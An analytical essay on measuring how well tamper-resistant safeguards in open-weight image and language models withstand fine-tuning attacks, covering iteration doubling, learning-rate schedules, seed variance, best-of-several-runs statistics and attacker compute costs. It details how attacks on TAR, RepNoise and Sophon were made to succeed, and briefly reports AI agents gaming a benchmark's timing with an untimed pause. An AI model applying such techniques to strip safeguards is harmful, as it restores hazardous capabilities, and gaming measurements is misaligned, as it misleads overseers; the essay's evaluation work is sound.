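In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues propose a simple check for attacks that stop too early. The attacks produce adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. Each iteration changes the picture a little without changing the model's weights. They advise testers to plot success against the number of iterations and then double that number. If success rises, the attack hadn't finished. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, and they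 mention cases that took a million.

Zloczower and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning, where the tester doubles the amount of training. The Sophon results show how this test can mislead. With Adam, doubling the attack from five to ten epochs changed accuracy only from 9.8% to 10.0%, so more training would have seemed unlikely to help. Doubling it again, to twenty epochs, raised accuracy to 50.2%.

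The check is much less informative when accuracy has never risen above chance than when an attack has made progress and then levelled off. A curve that is flat only because it has not yet started to rise passes the check as easily as one that would stay flat.

In a more useful item from the same checklist, Carlini and colleagues say that an attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture should always succeed eventually, and that if it doesn't, the tester is probably applying it incorrectly. Fine-tuning also has no limit on how far the weights can move, and CAFormer can reach over 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained from random weights. So better weights exist, and a run stuck at 10% has failed to find them. The tester should try to find out why before concluding that the safeguard does more than delay recovery.

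Even when more iterations no longer improve an attack, a stronger attack may exist. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines an image classifier whose designers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and to 10% with 250. More iterations made no difference, so this attack passed the doubling check. Repeating it three times for each picture reduced accuracy to 7%, and repeated runs of a different attack reduced it to zero.

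Each doubling of the fine-tuning compute that leaves accuracy unchanged also doubles the lower bound on the compute that recipe needs to recover the capability. This is useful if the safeguard is meant to increase the compute an attacker needs, but no number of doublings can prove that the safeguard is permanent.

### Learning-rate schedules

Saving copies of the model during one long attack takes less compute than running many shorter attacks, but it can mismeasure what the shorter attacks would achieve, because training programs usually change the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. The slow warm-up in the attacks of Zloczower and colleagues shows how large this error can be.

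The sum of the learning rates used so far is a rough measure of how far training can have moved the weights. At step 100, the long run was still in its 337-step warm-up, and this sum was about 15 times the peak rate. In a run planned for 100 steps, with ten steps of warm-up followed by the same kind of cosine decline as in the long run, the sum would reach about 50 times the peak. Judging a short attack by the copy saved at step 100 of the long run could therefore make the attack look much weaker than it is.

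The end of the learning-rate schedule causes a different error. If a cosine decline ends at zero, the recovery curve will flatten near the end whatever state the safeguard is in, because the learning rate during the last tenth of the decline is below 2.5% of its peak and those steps contribute less than 0.2% of the learning rate summed over the decline. To apply the doubling check properly, the tester has to start a new run with a schedule twice as long, rather than compare the halfway and final checkpoints of the same run.

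### An image generator attacked for 50 epochs

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, ran an attack that was long enough, at least in epochs, to look for gains late in training. Some artists make almost invisible changes to their pictures before publishing them, to stop others from editing or imitating the pictures with AI. To help these artists, Kang and colleagues trained part of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn any picture with these changes into a high-contrast pattern. The attacker retrains the model to treat such pictures normally.

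The researchers scored the protection by editing a protected picture and its unprotected counterpart in the same way and measuring how different the results looked. An ordinary model scores 0.225, and they count the protection as removed once the score falls to that level. With the simplest version of their defence, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.121 after one epoch of attack and stayed close to 0.121 through epoch 50.

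Their full method also trains the model against simulated attacks, using one that lasts a whole epoch to estimate where the attacker's weights will go. The model scored 0.743 at release, 0.714 after one epoch, 0.724 after ten and 0.622 after 20. Most of the decline came after epoch ten, so the attacker made a small gain late in the attack. A second run with the same settings had no such plateau. Its score fell from 0.734 to 0.495 by epoch 20 and to 0.424 by epoch 50, still well above 0.225.

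That is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse within 50 epochs, but the later scores are hard to interpret. After epoch 20, the main model stopped producing the intended pattern and its edits broke down into texture. The score measures only how different two edits look, so it can't distinguish working protection from a damaged model.

Incomplete versions of the method failed later and more clearly. Kang and colleagues tested three versions, each missing a different one of the three parts of the training objective. The score reached the removal level at epoch 10 in two versions and at epoch 20 in the other. A tester who stopped after an epoch or two would have counted all three as protected.

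They also recorded how far an attack moved the weights. The attacker's loss fell mostly in the first two epochs, but the weights kept moving, and by epoch 50 they were about six times as far from where they had started. The simulated attack moved the weights 59% as far as the real attack had by epoch 10, but only about a fifth as far as it had by epoch 50. An attack can therefore keep moving the weights away from the region the defence had prepared for even when its loss is nearly flat.

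Fifty epochs was also a small amount of training, because the attacker had only 73 paintings. The whole attack processed 3,650 images, counting repeats, while one epoch of the Sophon attack processed 50,000. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

### When a flat curve counts as evidence

A flat curve is useful evidence if readers can see that the attack works on an unprotected model and that the tester tried hard to make the curve rise. The report should include the original model's curve under the same recipe, continued until it levels off. It should also state where the protected run stopped, in steps and examples as well as epochs, and report the training needed for recovery as "more than" that amount. Kang and colleagues, for example, list the removal time of their full method as more than 20 epochs.

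Testers should also try several learning rates and at least one adaptive optimizer, and give each attack length its own schedule. Accuracy can stay flat while the model is still improving, so the report should also include the loss, the size of the gradients and the distance the weights have moved. If the gradients are tiny but growing, the tester should continue the fine-tuning.

A test is most informative if it continues until some attack succeeds, because it then measures how much compute at least one fine-tuning recipe needs. When a tester has compute for longer runs, some of it should go to runs where accuracy stayed flat. For Sophon, that would mean giving Momentum the same 30 additional epochs that Adam and Adadelta received.

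## Whether to judge by the average attack or the most successful one

Deng and colleagues also extended the attacks on Sophon that used a third optimizer, Adagrad. Its five runs averaged 9.9% accuracy at epoch 10, 12.0% at epoch 15 and 22.2% at epoch 20. After 50 epochs they averaged 49.8%, well below the roughly 65% that an attacker gets by training from scratch, so on average the safeguard passed the from-scratch test against Adagrad. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically lie from their mean, was 32.38 percentage points, so the average may not describe any of the runs.

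Deng and colleagues don't list the runs, so their individual results have to be inferred. Suppose three runs ended at 76.3% and two never left 10%, the score for guessing. Then

$$\text{mean}=\frac{3(76.3)+2(10)}{5}\approx 49.8,\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{3(26.5)^2+2(39.8)^2}{5}}\approx 32.5$$

which is almost exactly what they reported. (Some software divides by four instead of five when it calculates a standard deviation. In that case three runs near 73% and two near 14% would fit.) If the runs fell into two groups the other way round, with two successes and three failures, the successes would have needed at least 85%, more than the *original* model reached with Adagrad. And 76% is a believable figure for a run that escaped, because the Adam and Adadelta attacks ended at 75.6% and 78.8%.

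One conclusion doesn't depend on guessing the grouping. If every result lies between a minimum $m$ and a maximum $M$, then

$$M \ \ge\ \mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu-m}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Accuracy can't be below zero, so at least one Adagrad run must have finished above 66%, even on the less favourable way of calculating the standard deviation. The average attack did worse than training from scratch, and the best one did better.

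The same calculation makes an attack that Deng and colleagues dismissed look more successful. At a learning rate they considered too high for fine-tuning, the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs, with a standard deviation of 34.8. At least one of those runs must have passed 63%, while training from scratch gave 62.8% in the same test. If the failed runs were stuck at 10%, the best one passed 72%. The unprotected model's results varied nearly as much at this learning rate, so the safeguard probably didn't cause the variation. But an attacker who got a successful run could use that model and ignore the others.

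### The price of trying again

Suppose each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

and an attacker who keeps going until one works needs $1/p$ runs on average. If a run costs $c$, the expected cost is therefore $c/p$.

The Adagrad attack succeeded in three of five runs, so the natural estimate of its success probability $p$ is 0.6. Each run took 50 epochs, so an attacker who repeated the attack until it worked would need about 83 epochs on average, only two thirds more than if every run succeeded. The chance of at least one success is 84% with two runs and 99% with five.

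Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success probability $p$, though. Three successes in five are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any $p$ from about 15% to 95%, so the expected training needed for a success could be anywhere from 53 to 340 epochs.

Five failures say less than one might hope, too. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ failures in a row, set the chance of that streak to 5%:

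$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For five runs this gives $p\approx0.45$. All five Momentum attacks on Sophon stayed near 10% for 20 epochs, but that result is still compatible with an attack that works almost half the time and succeeds after 2.2 runs on average. A single failed run leaves $p$ as high as 95%. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly $3/n$. A tester needs 29 failures and no successes to bring the limit below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

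These limits are only for repetitions of one attack, at one length, on one protected model.

### The best of several runs

The formulas above need a target level that separates success from failure. Often there is no obvious target, and it is more useful to estimate how good the attacker's best model is likely to be after a given number of tries. Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed this kind of estimate in *Show Your Work* for comparing language-processing models. Researchers often tune one model much harder than another and report only the best result for each. Dodge and colleagues recommended plotting the expected performance of the best of $n$ models against $n$, so that readers could compare methods at equal budgets. They found that one published comparison had given its baselines too small a budget.

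The calculation starts from the fact that the best of $n$ runs is no higher than some value only if all $n$ are. If $F(v)$ is the chance that one run scores at most $v$, the chance that the best of $n$ does is $F(v)^n$. When runs either escape to a high score or stay at a low one, the expected best is simply

$$\text{low}+(\text{high}-\text{low})\big[1-(1-p)^n\big]$$

Here it is for the Adagrad attack, using the inferred scores of 76% and 10% and $p=0.6$.

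| Runs | Total epochs | Chance of at least one success | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 84% | 65% |
| 3 | 150 | 94% | 72% |
| 5 | 250 | 99% | 75% |

The published mean is the first row, which is the right figure only for an attacker who trains once and accepts whatever comes out.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that Dodge and colleagues' estimate is biased and tends to be too low. To estimate the best of five runs from a list of five results, the method in effect draws five times from the list and can draw the same run more than once, so it misses the best run about a third of the time. In the original setting, this bias makes a new method look slightly worse than it is, but in a safeguard test it makes the attacker look weaker, which is a more dangerous error. Tang and colleagues derive an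 unbiased alternative, but no formula can correct for a rare success that never happened in the test.

### Spread as an early sign

When one run of five leaves a plateau, the standard deviation rises twice as much as the mean. If that run gains 10 points and the others gain none, the mean rises by two points and the standard deviation by four. A growing spread can therefore show that an attack is starting to work while the average score is still close to chance.

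The Adagrad figures follow this pattern. The standard deviation was 0.1 at epoch 10, 2.4 at epoch 15, 12.7 at epoch 20 and 32.38 at the end. Scores of 10, 10, 18, 30 and 43 would reproduce the epoch-20 figures, though other sets would too. With Adam, the spread rose to 10.8 points at epoch 15 and fell to 1.6 by epoch 50, presumably because the slower runs caught up. The Adagrad spread never fell, which is another reason to think some of those runs were still stuck.

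The sign appears in a test that Deng and colleagues didn't extend. Their model protected against handwritten digits scored 11.3% with no spread at every measurement up to epoch 15, then 11.8% with a standard deviation of 1.0 at epoch 20. Those figures would result if four runs hadn't moved and one had gained 2.5 points. The gain may have been a temporary fluctuation. The spread for the VGG classifier jumped to 4.2 points at epoch 15 but was back to 0.7 at epoch 20, with accuracy still only 18%. Even so, a tester with compute for one more long run would do well to continue the digit run that moved.

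The absence of spread is no reassurance, since all five Adam runs sat on the plateau together until epoch 10.

### When a failed attack was just bad training

Fine-tuning is erratic even without a safeguard designed to make it so. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2021) studied ordinary language models that learned a task with some random seeds and failed with others. Earlier researchers had blamed small datasets and the loss of what the model learned in pre-training. Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to vanishing gradients, and made the results much more consistent by using a small learning rate and many more training steps. If the same holds for protected models, a failed run may only need more training, and $p$ will depend on how long the attacker trains.

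*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this choice matters for safeguards. It re-tested RepNoise and TAR on the models their designers had released, using only the kinds of attack each team had said its method could withstand.

The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every repetition of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, so the designers had reported their result correctly. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the model about as harmful as an undefended one.

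TAR's designers wanted to keep a model from answering questions about hazardous biology. They measured this with a four-choice test, on which guessing scores 25%. Qi and colleagues repeated three of their attacks. The designers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the other reached about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs for each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. Here too, the published figures were within the range of the new runs.

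Other ordinary choices mattered as much as the seed. Both teams had written their own training programs. When Qi and colleagues used a standard one from Hugging Face instead, the attacks became more successful and more consistent. The programs also differed in small ways, such as which parts of the text counted towards the loss, so it's hard to say exactly what made the difference. With an earlier version of the TAR model, wrapping the questions in the usual chat format and reading the whole reply instead of only its first token raised the score from about 25% to more than 45% without any retraining.

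Qi and colleagues also examined why some TAR attacks failed. In those runs, the gradients were enormous in the first few steps and the loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting updates wrecked the model. When they used a learning rate that rose more slowly and declined later, the spike largely disappeared and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy every time. The original attack had failed on most tries mainly because it was set up badly.

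This is a problem for the formula $c/p$, which treats $p$ as a property of the safeguard. An attacker can read the loss curve too. If the failed runs have a common cause and the attacker finds it, the next run is much more likely to succeed than the last, and a single change of settings removes the defender's advantage. Something similar may be true of Sophon and Adagrad, although nobody has published the curves that would show why some runs lagged.

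Qi and colleagues varied the seed and the training program but tested only two defences. Zloczower and colleagues followed up on the argument by testing six defences against longer attacks, but used one seed for each. Neither study shows how an attack's chance of success changes with training length.

### Averaging over different attacks

Averaging over dissimilar attacks can also hide a successful one. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) present TAR as the first method to prove robust in their red-teaming. According to Qi and colleagues, the main table reports the mean over 28 attacks, and 20 of them used the same biology dataset with different settings. Two of the 28 trained only a small set of added weights, a common technique that takes little compute, and these largely broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this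 themselves, but two attacks hardly affect the mean. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two take it to 60%, the mean is 27.5%.

The benchmark by Hong and colleagues contains an even clearer case. They fine-tuned each protected image classifier in four ways. H-NTL, a protection method that some of the same researchers had developed, scored 9.7%, 10.0% and 10.4% on the restricted pictures after three of the attacks, so those attacks recovered almost nothing. It scored 53.3% after the fourth, which updated all the layers and did not replace the final one. The average of the four scores, about 21%, isn't useful because it doesn't reflect the result of any of the attacks.

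Hong and colleagues' version of Sophon, which was already weak before the attacks, ended at 72.9% and 68.5% when the attacker updated every layer and at 24.5% and 16.8% when only the last layer was updated. They rightly mark the most damaging attack for each method instead of averaging. But they don't report the spread between seeds, so we can't tell from their figures how often an attacker would do that well, or whether the best possible run may have done even better.

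Adding attacks can raise the highest score but never lower it. The non-transferable model of Wang and colleagues reached at most 37.8% under the four fine-tuning attacks, but 44.3% under an attack designed for this family of defences that retrains the model only on permitted pictures. A worst-case score therefore partly depends on how hard the testers searched, so comparing two such scores is fair only if the searches were about the same size.

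*TamperBench* runs a fixed 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using earlier results to choose the next settings. It then keeps the most harmful model among those that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general test. For all 21 models in the main comparison, including the defended ones, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest harmfulness score for the model defended with TAR was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model, but TAR had cut the general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack.

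The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, the most harmful version of one Qwen model had a general test score of 18%, down from 59%.

*TamperBench* also reports the average over the malicious attacks and interprets it as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker would need. This is a sensible use of the average as a supplement to the maximum. But the 40 trials differ in their settings as well as by chance, so the share that succeed does not estimate $p$ for any one attack. All of these tests concern refusals rather than missing knowledge.

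Testers should retest the highest-scoring run on new questions to check whether it scored highest only because the original questions happened to suit it. If so, its score will fall, and the attacker has gained nothing. The score will hold up if a lucky seed produced a better model, which the attacker can keep. Retraining with a new seed serves a different purpose, which is to find out how much compute a second attacker would need.

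### Luck in building the defence

So far only the attack has varied, while the protected model has stayed the same. But the defender's training is also random, so the same method can produce a model that resists attack well in one run and poorly in another.

*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, acknowledges in an appendix that the defence's success depended on the random seed. With one seed, the defence withstood three epochs of a particular attack, but with another, the same attack broke it in one epoch. The researchers say that this sensitivity makes good defences harder to find, and that it is why they didn't report averages over seeds. Their main results all use a single standard seed. The remark about finding defences suggests that the seed changed the defence and not the attack, though the researchers don't state this outright.

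Few studies measure how much protected copies of the same model vary. Deng and colleagues seem to have varied only the attack across their five seeds, since they report each protected model's accuracy before the attack as a single figure with no spread. Their results still give some indication of how much the copies varied. Three of their tests include what appears to be the same Momentum attack on CAFormer. The comparison models agree closely across the three, at 62.2% to 62.7% from scratch and 84.9% to 85.0% for the original. The protected model averaged 14.3%, 12.0% and 10.6% after 20 epochs, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.9. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different copies. The differences are small, but none of these attacks had made real progress yet, and a small difference in accuracy at this stage could mean a large difference in when accuracy starts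 to rise.

More attacks on the same copy won't settle the matter. If a tester builds $k$ copies and attacks each one $n$ times, the uncertainty in the method's average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance between copies and $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between attacks on one copy. With a single copy, raising $n$ from five to 500 shrinks only the second term.

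Which variance matters depends on the claim. A developer about to release a model needs to know how much results vary on that one copy, because every attacker will download the same file. A researcher claiming that a *method* works needs to test several copies. Few people do this, probably because building each copy takes so much compute. One Sophon copy takes about 120,000 simulated updates to build, while a real attack takes 5,000.

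Variance between copies can also help the defender, because a developer could build ten copies, attack them all and release the one that lasts longest. Some of that copy's advantage would be luck in the test attacks, so the developer would need to test it again with new seeds before reporting its score. *TamperBench* did something similar, but varied the defence settings instead of the seeds. Under a deliberately weakened attack, a Qwen model protected by Booster scored 0.56 for harmfulness with the default settings and 0.07 after a search for better ones. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned model in the experiment still scored at least 0.82.

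### What failed runs are worth to the defender

A defender can fairly object that judging by the best run ignores the compute the attacker spent on the other runs, which should count toward the total. When each run takes a lot of compute, even a safeguard that only makes success unlikely gives substantial protection. The longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 34 chip-hours. If one such attack in a hundred worked, an attacker would need about 3,400 chip-hours on average to succeed, and many would give up before then.

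The objection is right about the accounting, but the saving is less secure than it looks. An attacker doesn't have to finish a run that is going badly. If successful runs cost $c_s$ and the attacker abandons failures after spending $c_f$, the expected cost is

$$c_s+\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f$$

Stopping Adagrad runs that had made no progress by epoch 20 would cut the expected total from 83 epochs to 63, provided none of them would have succeeded later. A low $p$ caused by unstable training may also rise, as TAR's did.

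An average cost also doesn't set a minimum. With $p$ at 1%, one attacker in a hundred succeeds on the first run. Qi and colleagues say that a defence can have some value by raising attackers' average costs without improving security in the worst case. They compare a well-stated claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that an expert with specified tools will need at least 15 minutes to break in.

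The average is the better measure of how often users remove the safeguard by accident. Someone who fine-tunes a released model for a harmless purpose will usually do it once and won't search for a seed that removes the safeguard. Among those users, $p$ is roughly the share who end up with an unsafe model, so halving $p$ roughly halves the number of unsafe models. Deliberate attackers need only one success among them, because whoever succeeds can publish the result. If 300 people each try an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%.

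## What the attacker's cost should be compared with

Deng and colleagues report that an attacker who kept fine-tuning their Sophon models until they recovered would end up 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points above training from scratch. They put the effort at ten times as much, since the protected model needed 40 to 50 epochs and training from scratch needed three or four.

The accuracy and effort figures in this comparison come from different points in the from-scratch run. Deng and colleagues measured the gain from about 65%, the best accuracy that training from scratch achieved. After three or four epochs, accuracy was still well below that. With the Adadelta optimizer, it had reached 59.7% after five epochs and 64.4% after 20. An attacker who wanted 65% from scratch would therefore have needed more than 20 epochs. The protected model took at most 50, less than two and a half times as many.

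### Cost by target level

The ratio depends heavily on the accuracy the attacker wants. This table uses the Adadelta attack throughout. Deng and colleagues published accuracy only at epochs 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and at the end of the extended run, so most entries are ranges. "Never" means accuracy levelled off below the target.

| Target accuracy | Epochs from scratch | Epochs from the protected model | Epochs from the original model | Protected ÷ from scratch | Protected ÷ original |
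|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Just over 1 | 15 to 20 | Under 1 | Roughly 15 | More than 15 |
| Near 60% | About 5 | 20 to 50 | Under 1 | 4 to 10 | More than 20 |
| 64% | 15 to 20 | 20 to 50 | Under 1 | 1 to 3 | More than 20 |
| 75% | Never | 20 to 50 | Under 1 | Only the protected model arrives | More than 20 |
| 85% | Never | Never | 1 to 5 | Neither arrives | Only the original arrives |

A tenfold ratio near 60% is possible only if the protected model took all 50 epochs to get there. That is unlikely, because it gained 25 points between epochs 15 and 20 and was then fewer than four points short. At the same pace, it would have passed 60% during epoch 21 and 64% during epoch 22, so the ratio would be about four at 60% and about one at 64%.

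A defender can cite the first row to argue that nobody would bother with the protected model, while a critic can cite the 75% row to argue that the protected model gave the attacker something that training from scratch could not. Both descriptions of the run are correct, but the higher targets seem more relevant because few people would put this much effort into a classifier that is wrong half the time.

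The last column, which compares the attack with fine-tuning the original model, is more favorable to the defender. The attack took more than 20 times as many epochs at every target from 60% to 75%, and no amount of training with this recipe brought the protected model to 85%. This is the right comparison for measuring how much the protection slowed an attacker who would otherwise have used this model, but it doesn't show whether the attacker needed the model at all.

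### A stronger from-scratch baseline

The comparison depends on how well someone could do by training from scratch if they tried. CAFormer is a large network that does best with a lot of data, and 65% is a poor score on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues' VGG classifier did better from random weights, reaching 75.0% after ten epochs. After 20 epochs, it matched the 78.8% that the protected CAFormer took up to 50 epochs to reach with Adadelta.

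People who specialise in fast training do far better. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a small network from random weights to 94% accuracy in 9.9 epochs. The run took $3.6\times10^{14}$ arithmetic operations on one Nvidia A100, a chip released in 2020. Many of the savings came from specialised tricks, such as setting the first layer in advance from image statistics. But even Jordan's plain version, with carefully chosen settings and the usual random image flips and shifts, reached 94% in 45 epochs. The extended attack on the protected model ran for about as many epochs and reached an accuracy 15 points lower. Each of Jordan's epochs almost certainly took much less compute too, since the network has 1.97 million weights and CAFormer has 53.9 million.

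With Jordan's method available, Sophon easily passes the from-scratch standard at every target, because an attacker could train a much better model in seconds than even the fully recovered one. But that model would also be much better than the original CAFormer, for which Deng and colleagues report a highest accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about Jordan's method would have had no reason to use CAFormer, so the protection took nothing from them.

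It also weakens part of the critics' case. The protected model no longer ends up more accurate than a model trained from scratch, so the attacker who continued for 50 epochs had not succeeded even partly in the conference reviewers' sense. The critics can still point out that accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose, because that observation doesn't depend on any baseline.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Jordan trained on all 50,000 pictures, while Deng and colleagues say their attacker had half of them. Jordan's program also processes six versions of each test picture before classifying it, and without this its accuracy is 93.2%. More importantly, Jordan put a lot of effort into tuning, and nobody has done the same for fine-tuning the protected CAFormer. The definition that Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares the best attack found on each side, so tuning only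 one side doesn't satisfy it.

Still, the size of the difference suggests a better way to ask the question. Let $C_O$ be the cost of reaching the target from the original model, $C_P$ the cost from the protected model, and $C_A$ the cost of the attacker's best alternative to both. The safeguard then adds

$$\Delta=\min(C_P,\,C_A)-\min(C_O,\,C_A)$$

to the attacker's bill. At a target of 75%, if the only alternative is to train CAFormer from scratch, $C_A$ is infinite and the safeguard adds somewhere between 19 and 50 epochs. If the attacker can train VGG instead, it adds about nine. If the attacker can use Jordan's program, it adds a few seconds at most. The attacker will take whichever route is cheapest, and that route sets the real cost whether or not it involves any training.

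### DETER in seconds and cents

Ratios also hide how large the numbers are. Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model, trained against medical text, took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to overcome as a model protected by filtering alone. A standard estimate for the arithmetic in training a language model is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four more to work out the update. With 1.03 billion weights and 2.09 million tokens, the attack on DETER comes to about $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations.

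To turn this into time and money, suppose the attacker rents one Nvidia H100 and runs it at $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of its rated maximum. Renters were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), although the median advertised price was $3.53. The last row assumes about 20 tokens of pre-training per weight, the ratio Glarou and Jaggi used.

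| Training run | Tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the filtered model | 0.10 million | $6.2\times10^{14}$ | 1.5 seconds | 0.1 cents |
| Attack on the DETER model | 2.09 million | $1.3\times10^{16}$ | 32 seconds | 2.5 cents |
| Pre-training the model from scratch | 20.6 billion | $1.3\times10^{20}$ | 88 hours | $240 |

The same 2.09 million tokens are 20 times the token count of one reference and one ten-thousandth of the other. The unfiltered model can't serve as a reference because its own loss is the target, so it needs zero tokens to reach it and the ratio is undefined. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms.

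The table's times are probably too short. The same method gives about nine chip-hours for the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which actually took about 34. If the estimate for DETER is also too low by a factor of four, that attack would take two minutes and cost ten cents. Restoring the ability to answer medical questions would take longer. But by the table's assumptions, even Glarou and Jaggi's extended attack of 16 million tokens would take about four minutes and cost 19 cents, which is far too little to put anyone off.

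The multiplier still matters as a research result. The experiment was meant to compare methods on models small enough to train many times, and a method that multiplies a trivial amount of compute by 20 might do the same to a large amount. But the DETER model itself does not take much compute to attack.

### A low bar for pictures and a high one for text

For a small image classifier, training from scratch is an easy standard for a safeguard to meet, because the labelled photographs the attacker needs for fine-tuning are enough to train a good classifier. Jordan's whole run used fewer operations than the 1.5-second attack in the table above.

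For a language model, the cost of training from random weights is very high, because it includes all the general training that lets the model understand a medical question. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens, the formula gives $2.3\times10^{22}$ operations, about 60 million times as many as Jordan's run. At the same chip speed and rental price, that takes 15,800 chip-hours and costs $43,000.

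So a safeguard on a small image model can easily meet the from-scratch standard even though the attacker needs very little compute to undo it, as may have happened with Sophon on CIFAR-10. A safeguard on a language model can fall short of that standard by a factor of thousands and still be useful. For language models, it is usually more useful to compare with the best similar model that someone else has published without protection. If one exists, $C_A$ is the compute needed to fine-tune that model, or zero if it already has the knowledge, and even a perfect safeguard adds very little.

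A developer whose model is well ahead of every other public model has a lead to protect, but that lead shrinks as other models catch up. The developer of an average model may be unable to increase the compute an attacker needs, however good the safeguard, because the attacker can use another public model instead.

### Data, skill and the search for settings

Compute was probably not the largest expense in a 32-second attack. The attacker also needs suitable documents, the skill to run the training, and settings that work.

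Medical papers are free. If a paper is about 7,000 tokens, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 300 papers, which an attacker could collect in an afternoon. In a more dangerous field, the documents might be scarce or secret. The WMDP collection and its tests cost $200,000, about eight million times the cost of renting the compute for the DETER attack.

The need for more data could make the twentyfold multiplier more valuable than it looks. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker went through the papers only once, so the attack on DETER used 20 times as many different papers as the attack on the filtered model, about 300 instead of 14. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test whether repeating papers works as well as using new ones. If it does, the multiplier is worth two cents. If it doesn't, a defender who multiplies the tokens also multiplies the documents the attacker has to find, which could be decisive in a field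 with only 50 useful documents. In the Sophon attack, the attacker saw the same pictures up to 50 times, so the extra cost was purely compute.

The reported cost also covers only the best run from a search over learning rates and warm-up lengths, with up to 100 steps per attempt. Runs at the next lower and next higher learning rates took longer to recover the capability or never did. An attacker who tried 15 combinations for the full 100 steps would use 61 million tokens, about 30 times as many as the best run, but renting the hardware for all 15 would still cost only around 70 cents.

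A search like this can also shrink the multiplier. If the attacker spends 61 million tokens finding settings for either model and then does the winning run, attacking the DETER model takes only 3% more tokens in total than attacking the filtered one. An attacker who stops each attempt as soon as it reaches the target would save far more tokens on the filtered model, which would keep the multiplier closer to 20. Attackers who used the common AdamW optimizer also made slower progress against DETER models trained with a less common one, Muon, so knowing how the developer trained the model helps the attacker.

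That kind of knowledge used to require an experienced engineer, but AI agents are starting to supply it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. By April 2026, four recent entries credited AI agents. The contest resembles real pre-training on a small scale, and developers have used at least one method from it, Muon, to train much larger models.

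The same is happening with CIFAR-10. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* gave several AI models 100 million tokens each to speed up the training of a classifier to 94% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut the record on one A100 from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 by starting with smaller images and enlarging them during training. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on the record, but they cut the measured time of an older program by Jordan by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule and adjusting other settings. An attacker needs this kind of tuning, though it is less impressive as research.

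Skill shouldn't be assumed to be free now, because the agents cost money. Even at ten cents per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $10, or about 400 times the rent for the DETER attack. Agents can also raise a measured score without making the intended improvement. Fulcrum's test program measured a 22% improvement from Fable, but only 7.6% was left once the researchers removed changes that exploited the way they measured time. In one case the agent had added an untimed 60-second pause before each run to let the chip cool down. Similarly, an attacker who asks an agent to raise a biology score could get a model that does well on the test questions but has little knowledge of biology, and an attacker without the skill to tune the training may not be able to notice.

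Even with these problems, attackers who use agents probably need much less skill for attacks that only require ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. Once skill is no longer a barrier, they mostly need data and compute.

### How long a tenfold multiplier lasts

Compute gets cheaper every year. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. If prices improve by a fraction $g$ per year, the time it takes for them to cancel a multiplier $m$ is

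$$t=\frac{\ln m}{\ln(1+g)}$$

For a tenfold multiplier and $g=0.49$, this gives 5.8 years. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for $g$, 36% to 66% a year, gives a range of 4.5 to 7.5 years. DETER's twentyfold multiplier would last about 7.5 years at the central estimate of $g$.

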